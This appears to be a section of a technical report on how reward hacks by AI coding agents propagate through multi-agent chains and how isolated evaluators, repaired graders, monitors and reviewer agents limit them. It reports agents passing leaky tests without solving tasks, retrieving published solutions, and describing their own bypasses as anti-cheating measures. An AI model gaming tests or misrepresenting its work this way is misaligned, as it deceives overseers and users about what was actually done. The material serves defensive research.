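A short calculation shows why hacks spread more easily on hard problems. Suppose a small share *x* of one agent's passing submissions are hacks, and the next agent sees *k* of those submissions.

1. The chance that the next agent sees one hack is about *kx*. The chance that it sees several is small enough to ignore.
2. An agent that sees exactly one hack produces a hack of its own with probability θ₁, so about *kx*θ₁ of all its attempts are hacks.
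3. An agent that sees no hacks passes the evaluator with probability *u*₀.
4. Only passing submissions reach the following agent. The share of hacks among them is about *kx*θ₁ / *u*₀.

From one agent to the next, the share is therefore multiplied by about

*R* = *k*θ₁ / *u*₀.

Hu and colleagues call *R* the propagation factor. If it is above 1, a small share of hacks grows, and if it is below 1, the share shrinks. Suppose each agent sees five examples and, if one of them is a hack, copies it with probability 0.1. If agents pass 40% of the problems without a hack, then *R* = 5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 1.25, and a 2% share of hacks grows to about 2.5% after one agent and 3.1% after two. If they pass 80%, *R* is 0.625, and the share falls to about 1.3% and then 0.8%. The agents are equally likely to copy a hack in both cases, but in the second they produce twice as many passing submissions without hacks,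 which dilute the hacks.

The theorem behind this formula makes several assumptions:

- Each agent draws its examples independently and at random from the previous agent's passing submissions, and may draw the same one twice.
- An agent's chances of cheating or passing depend only on how many of its examples are hacks, and they stay the same along the chain.
- Agents that see no hacks never produce one.
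- Agents have some chance of passing, however many hacks they see, and *u*₀ is above zero.

The formula also applies only while hacks are rare. If a chain starts with many hacks, their share may grow even when *R* is below 1.

Real chains can break the second assumption, because the comments become more persuasive. The researchers therefore estimated the factor, *R*, separately for hacks with and without a justification. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, the estimate was 3.40 with justifications (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) and below 1 without them. The interval is wide, so the speed of growth is uncertain, but even its lower end is above 1. A further theorem, which allows agents' behaviour to change along the chain, gives conditions under which hacks very probably persist if each agent makes enough attempts.

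The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to add good examples to the pool. If each new candidate for the pool comes from a stock of strictly checked solutions with probability π, the factor becomes

*R*(π) = (1 − π)*k*θ₁ / ((1 − π)*u*₀ + π).

In the example with *R* = 1.25, a π of about 9% is enough to bring the factor down to 1. For the Gemini chains, Hu and colleagues calculated a threshold of about 53%. The hacks spread when no solutions were added, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. At 69%, all three chains had stopped passing on hacks by the third agent. A stock of such solutions requires an evaluator that the agents have not fooled, so this remedy cannot replace a better evaluator.

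### Valid signatures on false passes

Hu and colleagues did not use signatures, so applying their result to signed verdicts is an inference. The leaky evaluator itself issued a pass for every confirmed hack. If it had signed those passes, every signature would have been valid. Proof-Carrying Messages would probably have marked the same runs as proven, since that label means only that the test command ran and reported success.

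The number and the method spread in different ways. The number spreads when several agents rely on the same verdict. If A's library earns a false "50 of 50", B can forward the signed verdict to C, and C can forward it again. If someone discovers the trick, each company can search its records for the library's digest to find the work that relied on the library.

The trick spreads when B copies it. Suppose A's library includes a file that alters the test report, and B adopts the file for its invoicing service because it looks useful. B sends the service to the same evaluator and receives a new pass with its own digest, date and nonce. C now holds two undeserved signed passes for two different artefacts. C finds no double counting when it compares the digests, because the evaluator did run twice. If the evaluator withdraws its verdict on A's library, its verdict on B's service still stands.

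These verdicts do have the same issuer, so once the test service has repaired its evaluator, B's operator can list every verdict the service signed before the repair and request new ones. Withdrawing only the verdicts on work that came from A would miss any agent that copied the method from B.

### How a false pass influences a team

An inflated pass rate can do harm even if no other agent copies the cheating. In one experiment by Hu and colleagues, an orchestrator assigned each problem to one of four coding agents, one of which cheated. It could see the agents' earlier submissions, their costs and how often they had passed the leaky evaluator. It was told to get as many problems solved correctly as possible at a reasonable cost.

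Several of the tested orchestrators chose the cheating agent more often than they chose a clean version of the same model under the same label. Some did so even without information about size or cost. The orchestrators themselves did not cheat, but the cheating agent's good record of passes brought it more work. It could then produce more bad examples for others to read.

In another experiment, an agent received four solutions to the same problem, one of them from a cheating source, and saw which had passed the leaky evaluator. It then wrote the team's final version. On problems where the cheating source's solution passed but none of the three clean ones did, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a confirmed hack 23.1% of the time with the Qwen source and 42.7% with the Gemma source. When at least one clean solution also passed, no tested model delivered hacks on more than 1% of problems. A false pass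 is thus most dangerous on problems that honest agents cannot solve, because it is then the only pass available.

### Moving the judgement out of the submission's reach

Hu and colleagues recommend checking final submissions with an evaluator that does not share the training evaluator's weaknesses. B's spot checks should likewise use different tests.

A more thorough remedy separates running the work from judging it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, a framework in which a trusted grader keeps the expected answers outside the environment that runs the submission. The submitted code can return answers but does not decide whether they are right.

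The researchers used AI agents to convert existing tasks from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench for command-line work and DeepSWE for longer software projects. The agents converted 180 of 202 tasks, at a median cost of about $10 per task. Most of the others needed something the framework does not support, such as a running service or a speed target. When grading the same work, SplitBench and the original graders agreed in 98.7% of comparisons. The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them, and SplitBench accepted none.

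Houlamy and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 5.5 the grading code, but not the expected answers, and asked it to pass without solving the tasks. It succeeded in 42 of 168 completed attempts. None of these successes came from a flaw in SplitBench, and 33 of them were possible because the original tests were too weak. Isolation stops a submission from changing the judgement, but it doesn't make weak tests stricter. Across this and a similar campaign with less information, the researchers found weak tests in at least 34 of the 180 tasks.

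Other benchmarks follow part of this approach. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write mathematics in a form that a computer can check. It copies the agent's submission into a fresh workspace built from trusted files, and a separate program then computes the verdict, whatever the agent reported. *sudo L7* (2026) takes the grade directly from the grader's output rather than from a file that the agent could edit, and compares the grading program's digest with that of its official release.

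For the billing library, the test service could run the code in one environment and compare the resulting invoices with the correct ones in another. The signing key should be in the second environment.

### Why evaluators need continual repair

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how much isolation achieves on its own. They moved the evaluators of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks into separate environments. A weaker AI model then repeatedly searched for remaining tricks, repaired the evaluator and checked that legitimate solutions still passed. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 then managed to cheat, and how often it solved the tasks honestly:

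| State of the evaluator | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed if the attacker can read the evaluator | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Isolated | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Isolated and repeatedly repaired | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Isolation more than halved the success of ordinary attacks but did little against an attacker that knew the evaluator. Houlamy and colleagues point out that this design still runs the submission's code where the evaluator decides the verdict. That may partly explain why SplitBench resisted informed attackers better, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

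Repeating the repairs also mattered. Zeng and colleagues tried making a single repair after collecting up to 15 successful attacks per task. Ordinary attacks then succeeded in 24.5% of attempts, about twice the rate after repeated repairs with the same safeguards for honest solutions.

The figures for informed attackers are another reason to hide the tests from the sending agents and have an auditor read them for B.

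Alibaba's Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed evaluator can stay effective as agents improve. A test measures only a stand-in for what the user wants, and training pushes a model to exploit any difference between the two. The team had removed later code changes from its training tasks, because they could reveal the solution, and had switched off internet access where a task did not need it. Agents still looked for published solutions, and runs in which they retrieved one passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs.

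The team therefore added a monitor that examines each agent's whole run, including its commands, network access and file changes. If the monitor finds a known shortcut, it reduces the reward. After each period of training, a reviewing agent looks for new shortcuts in recent runs, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list. Across three sets of software repair tasks, the share of runs that passed with a detected shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The same monitor supplied these measurements, so a run that passed by using an unlisted shortcut would be counted as passing without one.

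A signed verdict should identify the version of the evaluator as well as the test suite, because continual repairs may change the evaluator without changing the tests. SLSA's summaries already have an optional field for the versions of the issuer's tools. B's checker could then reject every verdict from a version with a known weakness, even if the signature is valid and the verdict has not expired.

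### Self-review

The easiest check to add is to ask the coding agent to review its own work. Hu and colleagues did this after every attempt in the experiment with a cheating planner, asking the agent whether its code solved the problem or exploited the grader, and telling it to rewrite the code if necessary. Every tested model produced fewer confirmed hacks with this step, but most still produced some.

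A related test suggests why self-review is unreliable. When Hu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B about the three bypasses, it correctly identified them as reward hacks. But when they asked it about using a bypass in its own solution, it sometimes described the bypass as a way to prevent cheating. Reinforcement learning under instructions that condemned cheating made this more common.

### Separate reviewing agents and the pass signal

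In the next experiment, a second model, which had no solution of its own to defend, read each submission and decided whether to release it. Reviewers blocked most of the hacks. When the researchers added a line stating that all automated tests had passed, most reviewers accepted more hacks. They were also generally more likely to accept hacks from closed commercial models than from open ones.

Language models that judge code are sensitive to other cues too. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tested how they assess code when the prompt contains hints about things like the code's origin or authority. Their decisions shifted considerably even though the code stayed the same.

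A signed verdict may affect a reviewing agent similarly or more strongly, because it looks more official than a plain line of text, but nobody in these studies tested this. B's operator can avoid the risk by having ordinary code check the signed verdict while the reviewer reads the work without seeing the verdict. B would accept the work only if both approve. The reviewer should preferably also be a different model from the coder. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) notes that language models may favour work that resembles their own.

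Hu and colleagues also let reviewers send work back for correction up to four times. Every tested reviewer reduced the number of hacks that reached the user, several to zero or nearly zero. But even those reviewers rejected some solutions the researchers had confirmed as genuine.

False rejections are a common problem with automated checks. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that AI models had written to check agents' tasks. In one batch, between 68 and 75 of 222 such programs rejected everything, and they caused more than 93% of the false rejections. A program that rejects everything also stops every faked score, so an operator who counts only the hacks it stops would rate it perfect. B's operator should therefore also test a reviewer on work known to be good.

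Reviewing agents can be careless too. When the Qwen team used a model to assess whole software projects, the model often read the code without running it, or ran the project's existing tests instead of writing its own. Sometimes it repaired a fault before grading the work, or explained away a failed test. Improving the instructions over four versions raised the share of cases in which the model picked the best of several projects from 57.9% to 67.4%, but adding still more rules lowered it to 59.6%.

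An imperfect reviewer can still stop a bypass from spreading. Suppose the reviewer accepts hacks with probability *a*_H and other passing submissions with probability *a*_N, and only accepted work reaches the next agent. Hu and colleagues show that the propagation factor then becomes

*R*_gate = *R* × *a*_H / *a*_N.

A reviewer that accepts 20% of hacks and 90% of other passing work lowers the estimated factor from 3.40 to about 0.76, so rare hacks die out. If the pass signal leads the reviewer to accept 30% of hacks instead, the factor is about 1.13 and they spread again. A reviewer that rejects hacks and other passing work at the same rate leaves the factor unchanged, however strict it is.
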